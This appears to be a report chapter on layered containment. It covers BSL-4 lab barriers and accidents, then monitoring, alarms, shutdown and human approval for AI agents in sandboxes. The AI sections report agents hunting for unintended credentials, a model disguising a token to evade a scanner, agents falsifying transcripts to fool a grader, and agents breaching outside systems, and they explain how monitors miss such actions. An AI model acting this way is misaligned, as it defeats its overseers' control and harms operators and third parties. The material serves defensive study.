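*Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (BMBL) distinguishes primary barriers, the safety equipment that encloses a microbe close to its source, from secondary barriers, which are part of the building. It treats protective clothing separately.

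The first primary barrier is a cabinet, whose type depends on the laboratory. For cabinet laboratories, the Federal Select Agent Program's *Inspection Checklist for BSL-4 Cabinet Laboratories* requires all work with infectious material to take place in a Class III cabinet, a gas-tight box with gloves fixed into its wall. The researcher therefore never shares air with the infectious material. In a suit laboratory, the cabinet has an open front, and a flow of filtered air keeps particles inside. The researcher wears a full-body suit with its own air supply. The pressure in the suit is higher than in the room, so air flows out if the suit gets a small tear.

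The room is the next barrier and the first secondary one. CDC's *Inspection Checklist for BSL-4 Core Laboratories* requires the walls, floor and ceiling to form a sealed shell, with seals around every pipe and cable. Pipes have two devices in series to stop liquid flowing back out of the laboratory. Fans hold the room at a lower pressure than its surroundings, so air leaks inwards if the shell has a gap. An interlock, a mechanism that prevents unsafe combinations of states, links the supply and exhaust fans so that the supply fan cannot push contaminated air out when the exhaust fan fails.

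Everything that leaves the room needs a treatment, and several of the treatments have a safeguard against skipping them:

| What leaves | Treatment | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Air | HEPA filters, which trap very fine particles | Leak tests and certification every year |
| Solid waste | Steam in an autoclave built through the wall, with a door on each side | The outer door opens only after a complete cycle |
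| Liquid waste | Heat, preferably, or another proven method | A yearly test that the treatment kills microbes |
| Equipment that heat would damage | A tank of disinfectant or a chamber of disinfecting gas | Only people authorised to enter the laboratory can reach the exit side |
| Live samples | A sealed container inside a second, unbreakable one, both passed through disinfectant | The inner container stays shut outside BSL-4 |
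| People | In a suit laboratory, a chemical shower for the suit; then a body shower for everyone | The exit route runs through the showers, except in an emergency |

Water from the body showers and toilets may enter the public sewer untreated, on the assumption that the cabinet, the suit and the chemical shower have kept the virus off the researcher's skin.

Only people with a scientific or support task may enter the laboratory, and they leave all their own clothes outside. *Biosafety Level-4 Laboratories in Europe* (Nisii, Castilletti and colleagues, 2013) reports that European laboratories track entry with personal badges and cameras and account for every portion of every sample.

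### Testing, training and medical checks

The barriers depend on regular work by staff. Before a BSL-4 laboratory opens, engineers must test whether it meets its design. They repeat the tests every year and after any significant change, and staff inspect the essential containment and life-support systems each day before work starts. Emergency power must start automatically for the exhaust fans, breathing air, alarms and door seals. These requirements apply the nuclear safety principle, described earlier, that an operator should not run a plant with a layer missing.

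Training usually happens one to one, inside a working BSL-4 laboratory. Nisii and colleagues doubt that training in a mock laboratory could replace this. They also want safety rules to be based on documented evidence, and cite BSL-4 scientists' opposition to a rule requiring two people in the laboratory at all times. US laboratories must hold a drill at least once a year and record what went wrong. After every drill or incident, they must review their safety plan and revise it if necessary.

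Medical surveillance is for cases where every barrier has failed without anyone noticing. Staff learn the symptoms of the diseases they work with, receive vaccines where they exist, and have access to a place for isolation and treatment. Under the US checklist, the laboratory needs a system for recording accidents, exposures and near misses. The system must also record unexpected absences that might be due to infection, since these may be the first sign of a leak.

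### Pressure differences between airtight rooms

Many BSL-4 laboratories also keep their rooms at different pressures, lowest where contamination is most likely, so that air flows from cleaner rooms to dirtier ones. At the Robert Koch Institute in Berlin, the pressure falls in steps from 20 pascals below the outside air in the first airlock to 240 below in the room for examining dead animals. (Normal air pressure is about 100,000 pascals.) German rules require these steps, and many other countries have similar rules.

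Kurth, Weber and Reichenbacher (2022) concluded in *Maintaining differential pressure gradients does not increase safety inside modern BSL-4 laboratories* that the pressure steps between the inner rooms are unnecessary. Two of the three worked at the institute whose laboratory they used as their example. They relied on calculations and one computer simulation, and did not measure contamination in the laboratory. They scaled the size of the spill from another team's experiments with bacterial spores.

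Their argument compares three movements of air for a room of 60 cubic metres:

- **Leakage through closed doors and walls.** Under the Canadian standard, a room at 500 pascals below normal pressure may lose no more than half of that difference in 20 minutes. This allows 0.45 cubic metres of leakage an hour, while the ventilation moves 900.
- **Opening a door.** With a difference of 40 pascals, 0.024 cubic metres of air flows into the dirtier room. The pressures are equal in less than a second, before the gap is wide enough for a person.
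- **Walking through.** In the simulation, a person drags about 0.76 cubic metres of air along, 32 times as much as the pressure difference moves.

They then assumed that someone drops a flask containing 10 billion viruses, of which about 2,000 become airborne. After five minutes of ventilation, each cubic metre of air contains about 14 viruses. A person who leaves then carries 10.9 viruses into the next room if the two rooms are at the same pressure, and 10.5 if they are not. Waiting longer makes a much larger difference than the pressure does, because after 20 minutes the concentration has fallen to 0.6 viruses per cubic metre.

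The comparison holds for any concentration, since the pressure difference always offsets about 3 per cent of the air the person drags. The claim that the remaining contamination is negligible is weaker. For a room with 48 infected guinea pigs in simple cages, Kurth and colleagues calculate 7 viruses per cubic metre with a formula for a single release that fades away, but the animals would release virus continuously. Balancing the study's release rate against its ventilation rate gives about 32 per cubic metre, more than four times as many. Kurth and colleagues acknowledge that large animals or large quantities of virus could change the risk, and recommend a separate assessment for each laboratory.

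The calculations also assume that the rooms are airtight. A pressure difference adds almost nothing while the seals work, but it is a second layer of protection, which matters mainly when the first has failed. A damaged seal between two inner rooms could go unnoticed until the yearly pressure test, because the ventilation controls have an error of about 45 cubic metres an hour, 100 times the permitted leakage. Kurth and colleagues accept the need for a backup at the outer boundary, where they would keep a pressure step at the chemical shower in case a door leaks. They did not calculate how much the inner steps would help if a door leaked.

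Engineers introduced the pressure steps between the 1960s and the 1980s, when laboratories were not airtight. Airtight construction became possible from the 1980s, but regulations still required the steps, and Kurth and colleagues found no published analysis of whether BSL-4 laboratories still needed them. An earlier study of BSL-3 laboratories had already found that the speed of the inward airflow, not the pressure difference, gave protection.

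Keeping an unnecessary layer complicates the controls. Whenever a door opens, the Berlin laboratory has to freeze the controls in both rooms to avoid large swings in pressure. Kurth and colleagues expect simpler controls to fail less often, though they give no failure rates. Their results justify reviewing such rules whenever the surrounding layers change. A good review would calculate what each layer contributes both when the surrounding layers work and when they fail. WHO's manual already allows this, since it calls for pressure steps only where they are necessary.

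### Infections and escapes from 2000 to 2021

Blacksell and colleagues searched journals, news reports and incident databases for infections acquired in laboratories and escapes of microbes from containment. They found 94 reports of infections, covering 51 kinds of microbe and 309 people, eight of whom died. Garbuglia and colleagues later described the 309 as incidents that include escapes, but Blacksell and colleagues were counting infected people and listed 16 escapes separately.

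The review attributes 69.3 per cent of the infections to procedural errors, 7.4 per cent to needle injuries and 7.1 per cent to spills. The first figure is strongly affected by one type of bacterium, *Salmonella* Typhimurium, which caused 154 of the infections, 150 of them through procedural errors. A single outbreak linked to US teaching and clinical laboratories accounted for 109. Without the Typhimurium infections, procedural errors explain about 41 per cent of the cases, which is still the largest category but no longer the majority.

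"Procedural error" is a very broad label that covers any known or suspected breach of safety procedures, including poor training and the choice of unsuitable equipment. Many of these errors are what James Reason called latent conditions, and blaming the laboratory worker would overlook them.

The infections are weak evidence about high containment, because only three of the 309 people caught a microbe from risk group 4. The 16 escapes are more relevant, since 12 involved group 3 and one involved group 4. Blacksell and colleagues attribute ten escapes to procedural error and one to an engineering failure, and give no cause for the other five. A broader search by Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues (2026), in *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, found 70 reported leaks between 1901 and 2024, of which 56 led to cases in the community. A leak that makes nobody ill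 is much less likely to be reported, so the share of all leaks that reach the public is probably lower than these figures suggest.

### SARS in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing

The SARS epidemic ended in July 2003. Over the next ten months, the virus infected staff or students at laboratories in three cities.

In August 2003, a student in Singapore caught SARS in a BSL-3 laboratory while working with a sample of West Nile virus that was contaminated with SARS virus. The separation between the laboratory's stocks had failed, and Garbuglia and colleagues also list poor training, poor records, a shortage of freezers and faulty air filters. The student could not take precautions against SARS virus because it was not supposed to be in the sample. Blacksell and colleagues count 84 people as exposed, but nobody else fell ill. Isolating the student and quarantining contacts limited the harm.

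The Taipei case, in December 2003, came from a BSL-4 laboratory. Investigators thought the researcher had probably caught the virus after opening a sealed transfer chamber without adequate protection to clean up spilled waste. The chamber, the primary barrier, was physically sound, but opening it for cleaning broke containment. The researcher attended a conference in Singapore before symptoms appeared. Quarantine again limited the harm, and none of the 74 people exposed became a case.

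The Beijing outbreak in spring 2004 spread much further. Chinese investigators linked it to virus that staff at the National Institute of Virology had treated to kill it and then taken to a laboratory with weaker protection. The treatment had not worked, and nobody had checked it properly. Medical surveillance then failed too, and one researcher who fell ill travelled home to another province, where her mother caught the virus and died before doctors recognised the disease. Hospital isolation and a large quarantine eventually stopped the outbreak.

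Case counts differ even for this well-studied event. Blacksell and colleagues report 11 cases among 747 people exposed. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* (Manheim and Lewis, 2022) records two infected researchers and cites sources that give either six or 11 further cases.

In all three cities, public health officials, not the laboratory's own barriers, stopped the virus once it had infected someone. They used measures they had practised during the epidemic a few months earlier. A less familiar virus, or one that spreads before symptoms appear, would have been harder to contain.

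### Drains, filters and disinfectant

In August 2007, foot-and-mouth disease broke out on farms near Pirbright in southern England. The strain dated from 1967 and no longer circulated among animals, but vaccine makers still used it, so the nearby laboratories were the suspected source. A government research institute and a vaccine company shared the site, and waste water from both went through the same drains to a final treatment plant. The first treatment did not reliably kill all the virus, so the drains could contain live virus and were in effect part of the containment. The drains were old and damaged, and contaminated water leaked from them into the soil. Vehicles probably then carried the soil off the site.

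The shared drain was the layer that failed. This was a common-cause failure, the kind the dependency table earlier in this report would expose. Better rooms, filters or suits in either organisation would have made no difference. Culling infected herds and banning livestock movements limited the harm.

Poorly treated exhaust air has caused worse accidents. At a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979, according to Dhawan and colleagues, staff removed a clogged exhaust filter and did not replace it, and the machines ran for several hours without one. Anthrax spores drifted over part of the city. Soviet reports gave 96 cases and 66 deaths, but the true numbers are unknown. In 2019, a vaccine plant in Lanzhou, China, used expired disinfectant, and *Brucella* bacteria escaped into the air. The city's health commission had reported 10,528 infections by the end of November 2020. In both places,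 the failed treatment was apparently the last barrier between the plant and its neighbours, so little except medical care could then limit the harm.

### The anthrax samples of 2014

In June 2014, staff at a CDC laboratory in Atlanta treated anthrax bacteria with a chemical to kill them, so that colleagues could analyse the samples in rooms with less protection. They put some of the material in growth dishes to check that the bacteria were dead, saw no growth after 24 hours, and sent the samples on. About a week later, a staff member noticed bacteria growing in one of the dishes.

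The treatment had failed to kill the bacteria, and the 24-hour test meant to verify it was too short to detect the failure. Once staff believed the bacteria were dead, they had no reason to use the cabinets, respirators and restricted rooms that would otherwise have protected them, so one false assumption removed several layers of protection at once. Staff later discovered growth in a dish, which limited the harm by allowing CDC to offer preventive antibiotics to dozens of people who might have inhaled spores. None of them fell ill, but this was partly luck, since staff might well have thrown the dishes away before anyone noticed the growth.

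The same mistake came to light again in 2015, when a US military laboratory at Dugway, Utah, was found to have shipped live anthrax after treatment that had not killed all of it. BMBL's sixth edition added an appendix on killing microbes and verifying that they are dead. Under the US checklist, a laboratory may now open a BSL-4 sample outside BSL-4 containment only if it has its own test data showing that the treatment works.

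A check by the recipient can catch errors too. Also in 2014, a CDC influenza laboratory sent out a mild strain of bird flu without knowing it was contaminated with the highly dangerous H5N1 strain. The receiving laboratory discovered the contamination. It was also a high-containment laboratory, so it already had barriers in place.

### Missing reports and missing denominators

All of these figures come from accidents that somebody chose to make public or had to. Chatham House's *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches* notes that few countries require laboratories to report accidents. Manheim and Lewis describe the incentives not to report them: workers expect blame, laboratories may lose funding, and governments want to protect their reputations. They collected 71 accidental and deliberate events, only three of which an earlier review of the medical literature had found.

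Uneven reporting also distorts comparisons between countries. North America accounts for 79 per cent of the infections in Blacksell and colleagues' review, probably more because of open reporting than greater danger. Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues (2025), in *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections*, extended the search to 2024 and found 712 infections, but concluded that most causes were unknown or under-reported. This is another reason not to treat 69.3 per cent as a general rate of human error.

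Canada has better data because it has required licensed laboratories to report incidents since 2016. *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022) reports 322 incidents that exposed 668 people. Nine of those people (1.3 per cent) became infected, and none passed the infection on. Most of the nine were highly educated or had long experience, so inexperience does not explain these cases. Staff recognised only four of the nine exposures when they happened and identified the other five after someone fell ill. The total omits exposures that nobody noticed and that caused no illness, so the true chance of infection per exposure could be lower than 1.3 per cent.

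An accident rate also needs a denominator, such as the number of workers or hours worked. For US laboratories with the most tightly regulated microbes and toxins, *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* gives 639 reports of possible releases from 2004 to 2010. Eleven involved infections, none of which led to a death or further spread. About 10,600 people had approved access in 2010. If that number was typical, there were about 1.5 infections per 10,000 approved people a year, but this rate does not account for how often each person worked with a microbe, or at which biosafety level.

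The number of high-containment laboratories worldwide is uncertain. Garbuglia and colleagues cite counts of 43, 69 and 110 for BSL-4 alone, which differ partly because some sources include laboratories under construction. Blacksell and colleagues suggest that infections with the most dangerous microbes may be rare both because the requirements are stricter and because few people handle those microbes. Nobody can separate the two effects without records of the hours worked or procedures performed at each biosafety level.

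## Monitoring, alarms and shutdown

Staff at Canadian laboratories noticed most of the exposures that led to infection only after someone fell ill. A sandbox operator has better information, because almost everything an agent does passes through software that can record it. But the operator still has to find the few actions that matter among many harmless ones and stop the agent in time, which is difficult.

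Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that met a login error partway through a task. Instead of asking the user, it searched settings files and other stored values for a different access token. Suppose a coding agent does the same, finds a cloud key that nobody meant it to use, and tries to log in with it. The response has six steps, and each can fail:

1. A sensor records the search and the login attempt. It may not cover that machine, or the agent may have altered the log.
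2. A rule or a monitoring model raises an alert. It may miss behaviour that nobody foresaw.
3. Someone on duty triages the alert, which means working out whether it is real and how serious it is. False alerts may bury it, or the person may see only one piece of a larger pattern.
4. Someone with authority decides whether to stop the agent. That person may be asleep, or staff may not know whose decision it is.
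5. A control outside the sandbox shuts the agent down. It may miss other copies of the agent, or programs that the agent left running elsewhere.
6. Staff preserve the logs and disks. If they reset the sandbox first, they destroy the evidence.

The first five steps must all work to stop the agent, whereas layers in a defence back each other up. If each of the five works 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, they stop the agent in only 77 per cent of cases.

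### What operators can watch

| Sensor | What it shows in this example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| System calls | Which files the agent's programs opened, and whether any program gained new privileges | The purpose of the search |
| Network traffic | The connection to the cloud provider and the amount of data sent | The contents of encrypted connections |
| Use of credentials | Which key the agent tried, and for what | Which run tried it, if several runs share a key |
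| Written reasoning | The plan to look for another key, perhaps before the search begins | Plans that the model does not write down |

Many models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they act or answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found that monitoring this text can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. But this safeguard is fragile. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) found that penalising models for "bad thoughts" did not stop most of the misbehaviour and made the models hide their intent. Developers who want to keep the safeguard therefore have to be careful about penalising models during training for what their reasoning reveals.

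Monitoring a model's actions can catch some of what monitoring its reasoning misses, because a model that conceals its reasoning still has to act, and the action may break a rule. Monitoring the reasoning is also useful because it may reveal a bad purpose behind an action that looks harmless.

Some harm appears only across a series of actions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a scanner blocked it for using an access token, the model disguised the token so that the scanner no longer recognised it. Each step could look acceptable alone, although the model's reasoning explicitly described getting round the scanner. OpenAI then built a monitor that reads the whole run and can pause it until the user has looked at it. Raftari would add a monitor that compares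 runs to detect when separate agents start sharing information or converging on the same outside target.

### Logs that the agent cannot change

A monitor is unreliable if agents can alter the record it reads. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined transcripts from the July 2026 incident at OpenAI. The agents wrongly believed that an automated grader would check how they had obtained their answers, so they looked for ways to alter their own transcripts. They found a way to make it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. Roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained falsified passages, all of them small. The sample covered only agents that had joined an unauthorised message board, so 7 per cent is not a rate for agents in general.

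OpenAI reported that none of the manipulation attempts it observed had affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. OpenAI and Wijk and colleagues may be describing different records. Wijk and colleagues published before seeing OpenAI's report, so they could not address the difference. Both found that the agents were mainly trying to deceive the automated grader, and both found little or no sign that the agents were targeting human reviewers.

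The operator needs a record that does not depend on the agent's environment. A transcript shows what the agent asked for and what came back, while a log kept by the host can show what ran. The host should send each log entry to a separate machine as soon as it is written, much as Airlock keeps its audit record on an outside service. That machine should accept new entries but block edits and deletions. Numbering the entries makes it possible to spot missing ones. An alarm should also go off if entries stop arriving, since a crash and a disabled sensor look the same from outside.

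The connection that carries the logs is also an opening in the sandbox. Raftari lists logging services among the indirect escape routes that testers should try. Log entries can also contain hostile text, so a language model that reads them needs protection against planted instructions.

### Decoy credentials and other tripwires

A decoy credential, or honeytoken, looks like a real password or key but gives access to nothing. No legitimate task needs it, so any attempt to use it is suspicious. If the cloud key in the example were a decoy that the operator had left in the settings file, the login would fail and the attempt would alert the security team. Putting a different decoy in each sandbox would also let the team identify which run used it.

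Defenders used such decoys long before AI agents existed. In 1987, Clifford Stoll, an astronomer who managed computers at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California, created fake documents about missile defence to keep an intruder connected long enough to trace. They included a postal address for requesting more information. When a request arrived by post, Stoll could be almost certain that the sender had seen the fake files.

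Decoy files, accounts and servers work in the same way, as does the distinctive text Anthropic placed in its chat thread after the February exercise. Since the July incident, OpenAI has been adding "deception-based tripwires" and automated probes to its research systems; the probes regularly test whether the controls still work. Raftari recommends that all secrets in a test sandbox be synthetic or decoys unless the work requires real ones.

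A tripwire catches only an agent that touches it, so it cannot replace broader monitoring. Reading a decoy key raises no alarm unless a sensor monitors the file. If the sandbox has no route to the cloud provider, an attempt to log in with the decoy key never reaches the provider, so the network filter has to detect the key instead. Ordinary software can also cause false alarms, for example when a backup program opens every file. A capable agent may suspect a decoy and leave it alone, but it would then have to be equally suspicious of real keys.

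### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a company's agents take one million actions a day, ten of which are harmful, and a monitor catches 90 per cent of harmful actions but wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless ones. Each day, the monitor would raise nine true alerts and about 1,000 false ones.

Fewer than one alert in 100 is real, even though the monitor wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of harmless actions. At five minutes per alert, triage would take about 84 hours a day, enough to occupy more than ten people full time. Making the monitor more sensitive would barely help, because catching all ten harmful actions instead of nine would add only one true alert a day. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.01 per cent would cut false alerts from about 1,000 a day to about 100.

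A second check can bring a similar reduction, but its effect depends on how the operator combines the results. The table assumes that every monitor performs as above and that their errors are independent:

| Rule for raising an alert | Harmful actions caught, of 10 | False alerts a day |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 9 | 1,000 |
| Both of two monitors must flag the action | 8.1 | 1 |
| Either of two monitors may flag it | 9.9 | 2,000 |
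| At least two of three monitors must flag it | 9.7 | 3 |

Requiring two monitors to agree almost eliminates false alerts but raises the number of missed harmful actions from 1 with a single monitor to 1.9. With three monitors, any two of which must agree, the number missed is about 0.3.

Independence matters as much for monitors as it does for barriers. Some legitimate actions, such as a mass deletion that the user requested, look dangerous to almost any monitor. If 5 per cent of each monitor's false alarms come from actions that all monitors wrongly flag, requiring two monitors to agree before raising an alert still produces about 50 false alerts a day, instead of the one expected if their errors were independent. The second check should therefore use different evidence from the first. For instance, a check of the agent's reasoning and a check of its network connections are less likely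 to be wrong about the same actions than two models reading one transcript.

### How well automated reviewers perform

Claude Code's auto mode allows file reads and edits inside the project, which cannot do much harm, and sends riskier actions to a classifier, a model that decides in two stages whether to allow them. The first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the same material before making the final decision.

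Anthropic tested the pair on 10,000 real actions by agents working for its employees, and on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped what the user wanted. The second stage cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5 to 0.4 per cent, but raised the share of overeager actions missed from 6.6 to 17 per cent. It removed about 95 per cent of the first stage's false alarms, but also released about 11 per cent of the overeager actions that the first stage had stopped.

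Anthropic's statement that auto mode catches roughly 83 per cent of overeager actions is based on only 52 cases, so the true share missed could plausibly be anywhere between 9 and 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a request to tidy up a proposed code change does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

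The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages. Leaving these out prevents the agent's explanations from leading the classifier to a bad decision and keeps most planted instructions out of its input. Including them also made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a comparable feature. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a second agent that reviews the main agent's requests to act outside the sandbox. In the paper's illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The second agent approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After those refusals, the main agent found a safer way to continue in four cases and asked the user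 in three.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports newer figures from a study of 1,053 paid testers. The researchers replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Auto mode blocked 89 per cent of these commands, while the testers rejected 13.6 per cent.

| Source | Dangerous actions in the test | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 52 real overeager actions | 83% |
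| Anthropic | 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 94.3% |
| Trębacz and colleagues, April 2026 | Synthetic overeager actions | 90.3% |
| Trębacz and colleagues, April 2026 | Synthetic prompt injections aimed at running code or stealing data | 99.3% |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | One planted command in each of 1,053 sessions | 89% |

The rows cannot be used to rank the products, because the tests differ. The figures are lower for real overeager actions than for invented ones, probably because a real agent's mistake looks like ordinary problem-solving. The August article also reports that none of 720 prompt injections succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode, but this is weak evidence about the reviewer itself, because the average success rate without auto mode was already only 0.09 per cent.

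An automatic block can tolerate more false alarms than an alert that goes to a person. Blocking 0.4 per cent of harmless actions would mean about 4,000 mistakes per million, but each usually leads to just one retry, because the agent is told the reason and tries another route. Neither product is designed to catch a model that deliberately hides its aims. Trębacz and colleagues warn that such a model could make a harmless-looking request, or do its damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check actions.

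### When isolation keeps the monitor out

Many companies protect their computers with endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which runs on each machine and reports suspicious activity to the security team. When corporate security teams assessed Claude Cowork, they asked Anthropic why their EDR software could not monitor activity inside it. The virtual machine that confined Claude also blocked the EDR software, so the agent and everything it ran appeared as one opaque program. In response, Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this does not replace live monitoring, since an alert based on those logs may come too late to stop anything.

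Putting a sensor inside the virtual machine restores the view of files and commands, but an agent that takes control of the machine can disable the sensor or feed it false information. A sensor on the host is out of the agent's reach, but it observes mainly what crosses the boundary. The host of an ordinary virtual machine can also inspect its memory, though turning raw memory into a list of files and programs is difficult. Confidential virtual machines, such as Airlock's, are designed to prevent the host from inspecting their memory.

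Operators can use sensors both inside the sandbox and on the host, and treat a disagreement between them as an alert. If the sensor inside records no outgoing connections but the host's filter records one, somebody should investigate, even if the connection looks harmless.

### OpenAI's response rules of August 2026

After the July incident, OpenAI set rules for responding to alerts. Its monitors examine the reasoning and actions of models that use tools, and the company aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. The most severe alerts, such as those for a breach of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour, and those staff can end the experiment. If they cannot show conclusively within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a system to terminate evaluations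 when nobody answers a page quickly.

In June, staff traced a genuine alert to an evaluation and advised that stopping it was unnecessary. The new rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, so uncertainty leads to a pause. This is practical only if severe alerts are rare, because 1,000 false ones a day would mean a new dispute about pausing every minute and a half.

An hour may still be too long. The internal model that OpenAI described in July needed about an hour to find a way round its sandbox. In the Hugging Face incident, 26 minutes passed between the first disclosure of a server's internal settings and agents sharing working credentials with one another. Raftari proposes measuring the shortest time in which an agent could do harm and comparing it with the time needed to alert someone, decide and stop the agent, under a realistic workload. If the agent could do harm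 before anyone could stop it, a control has to hold the action before it runs.

### Why hindsight tests are weak evidence

OpenAI estimates that the reasoning monitor it was using by August would have caught the initial activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate suggests that the warning signs were visible in the agents' reasoning, but it is much weaker evidence that the monitor would catch the next incident.

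The company already knew what had happened, and it acknowledges that hindsight improved its searches for this kind of behaviour. It did not say how many false alerts the same monitor would have raised in the preceding weeks, which affects whether anyone would have taken the page seriously. A page also does not guarantee that the evaluations will be stopped. Staff investigated real alerts in June and early July, but the evaluations still continued or resumed.

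OpenAI's July test of its whole-run monitor had a similar weakness. The company replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved, and the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before. OpenAI noted that the model might not repeat the same actions in a replay. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, objected that OpenAI had not explained how the system would catch behaviour that nobody had anticipated.

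A stronger test uses cases that the monitor's designers have never seen. Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, did this for auto mode. It showed Anthropic a set of successful synthetic attacks, then tested the company's improved classifier on other attacks that Anthropic had no access to. The improved classifier caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2 per cent of those that the earlier version had caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent. This suggests that the improvement was general, though the test did not measure how staff would respond to an alert.

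### Stopping every copy and keeping the evidence

Ending one program may not stop an agent that has copies, accounts or stored instructions elsewhere. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI's responders disabled 311 storage areas agents had used to exchange messages and removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created. By 23 July, staff reported they had shut down all work involving the family of internal models, but six days later they had to shut down another, little-used version. OpenAI is now building a tool to halt evaluations across the company by type of work, agent or task. Like logs, the stop control needs to run on accounts and machines that the agent cannot reach.

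Before wiping an affected machine, responders need to copy its disk and, if possible, its memory. Cutting its network connection limits further harm while they make the copy. In July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among preserved files from an outside account that its agents had used. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to an intrusion into its own systems. The match helped both companies recognise that they were investigating the same incident.

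Evidence also has to be complete, because a search that finds nothing is reassuring only if the searchers can show they looked at every run. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation sessions after its own agents had reached real systems during tests. According to Raftari, the review initially missed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which staff found only when they examined sessions they had left out.

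### Shutdown by default and shutdown by decision

OpenAI's rules still rely mainly on shutdown by decision, in which the agent keeps running until someone intervenes. A broken sensor, a lost message or a sleeping engineer therefore leaves it running. Industrial safety systems often use shutdown by default, in which a machine runs only while something actively permits it. On most trains, air pressure keeps the brakes off, so a burst hose stops the train. In many nuclear reactors, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core. If the power fails, the rods drop in and stop the chain reaction.

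An AI sandbox can work the same way if the host carries out the agent's actions only while the agent holds a permit that expires after a few minutes. A service outside the sandbox would renew the permit as long as the sensors respond, the logs keep arriving and no serious alert is open. Raftari's proposed control system also refuses any action without a valid authorisation. Auto mode has a limited version of this safeguard. It hands control to the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, and in the original design it ended the program if no user was available.

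Shutdown by default causes more unnecessary stops, and staff who experience too many may disable the mechanism. Industrial plants reduce this problem by using three sensors and stopping when any two indicate danger, the same rule as in the last row of the false-alert table. A single faulty sensor then cannot cause or prevent a stop.

A shutdown must also leave the system in a safe state. A pilot cannot safely switch off an aircraft's engines in flight, and a reactor needs cooling long after the chain reaction ends. Halting an AI evaluation usually wastes only computing time, so it is a good candidate for shutdown by default. Stopping an agent halfway through changing a customer database is harder, because the data could be left unusable. The operator could block new changes and supervise the agent while it finishes or reverses the current one.

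Raftari suggests two thresholds for the estimated risk that a run will cross its boundary. The system pauses the run for independent review if the estimate exceeds the lower threshold, and terminates that run and all related ones if it exceeds the higher. The operator has to set both thresholds before the evaluation starts and test how many harmless runs they stop and how many dangerous ones they miss.

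## Human approval and two-person rules

When an agent pauses halfway through changing a customer database, a person has to decide whether it may continue. Operators call this human review, but they use the term for four jobs that require different knowledge and amounts of time.

| Job | Question for the reviewer | Knowledge needed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving a single action | Should this command run now? | What the command does and what the user asked for | Seconds or minutes, while the agent waits |
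| Approving a change to the sandbox | Should the agent have this access from now on? | The threat model, and everything else the new access permits | Minutes or hours; rarely urgent |
| Watching a run | Is the agent still doing its task? | What normal progress looks like | Continuous attention, with perhaps seconds to react |
| Reviewing records afterwards | What did the agent do, and what needs repair? | The project, the logs and how to undo changes | Hours or days; too late to prevent harm |

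Claude Code originally asked for permission before every file change, command and network connection. Anthropic thought this was workable only because most users were developers who could read the commands. The company did not expect the office workers who use Claude Cowork to be able to judge a command that finds and deletes temporary files, so it gave Cowork a virtual machine whose limits do not depend on the user's approval.

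A change to the sandbox deserves more thought than a single command because it affects every later command. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had made such a change by writing a rule that lets certain commands run without approval. About 5 per cent allowed every command. Another 43 per cent allowed a program such as Python, which can run any script the agent writes, so the permission is nearly as broad.

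Experienced users tend to watch the run instead of approving each step. New users approve actions automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users do so about twice as often, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* (2026). But experienced users also interrupt Claude more, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users, according to Anthropic's February 2026 study, which The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reproduces. The figures do not measure whether people interrupted at the right moments. Anthropic expects watching to become less reliable as agents write more complicated commands and work in groups.

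*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing records after a run cannot replace oversight during it, because some harm is irreversible and the finished output does not reliably reveal an agent's errors. Later review is enough for edits to a project whose earlier versions the developer can restore.

### What a 93 per cent approval rate means

Anthropic's usage data showed that users approved about 93 per cent of permission requests. The company concluded that the more requests people saw, the less attention they paid to each, a problem known as approval fatigue. Its first response was the sandbox that cut requests by 84 per cent. In August 2026, Anthropic put the approval rate at 97 per cent.

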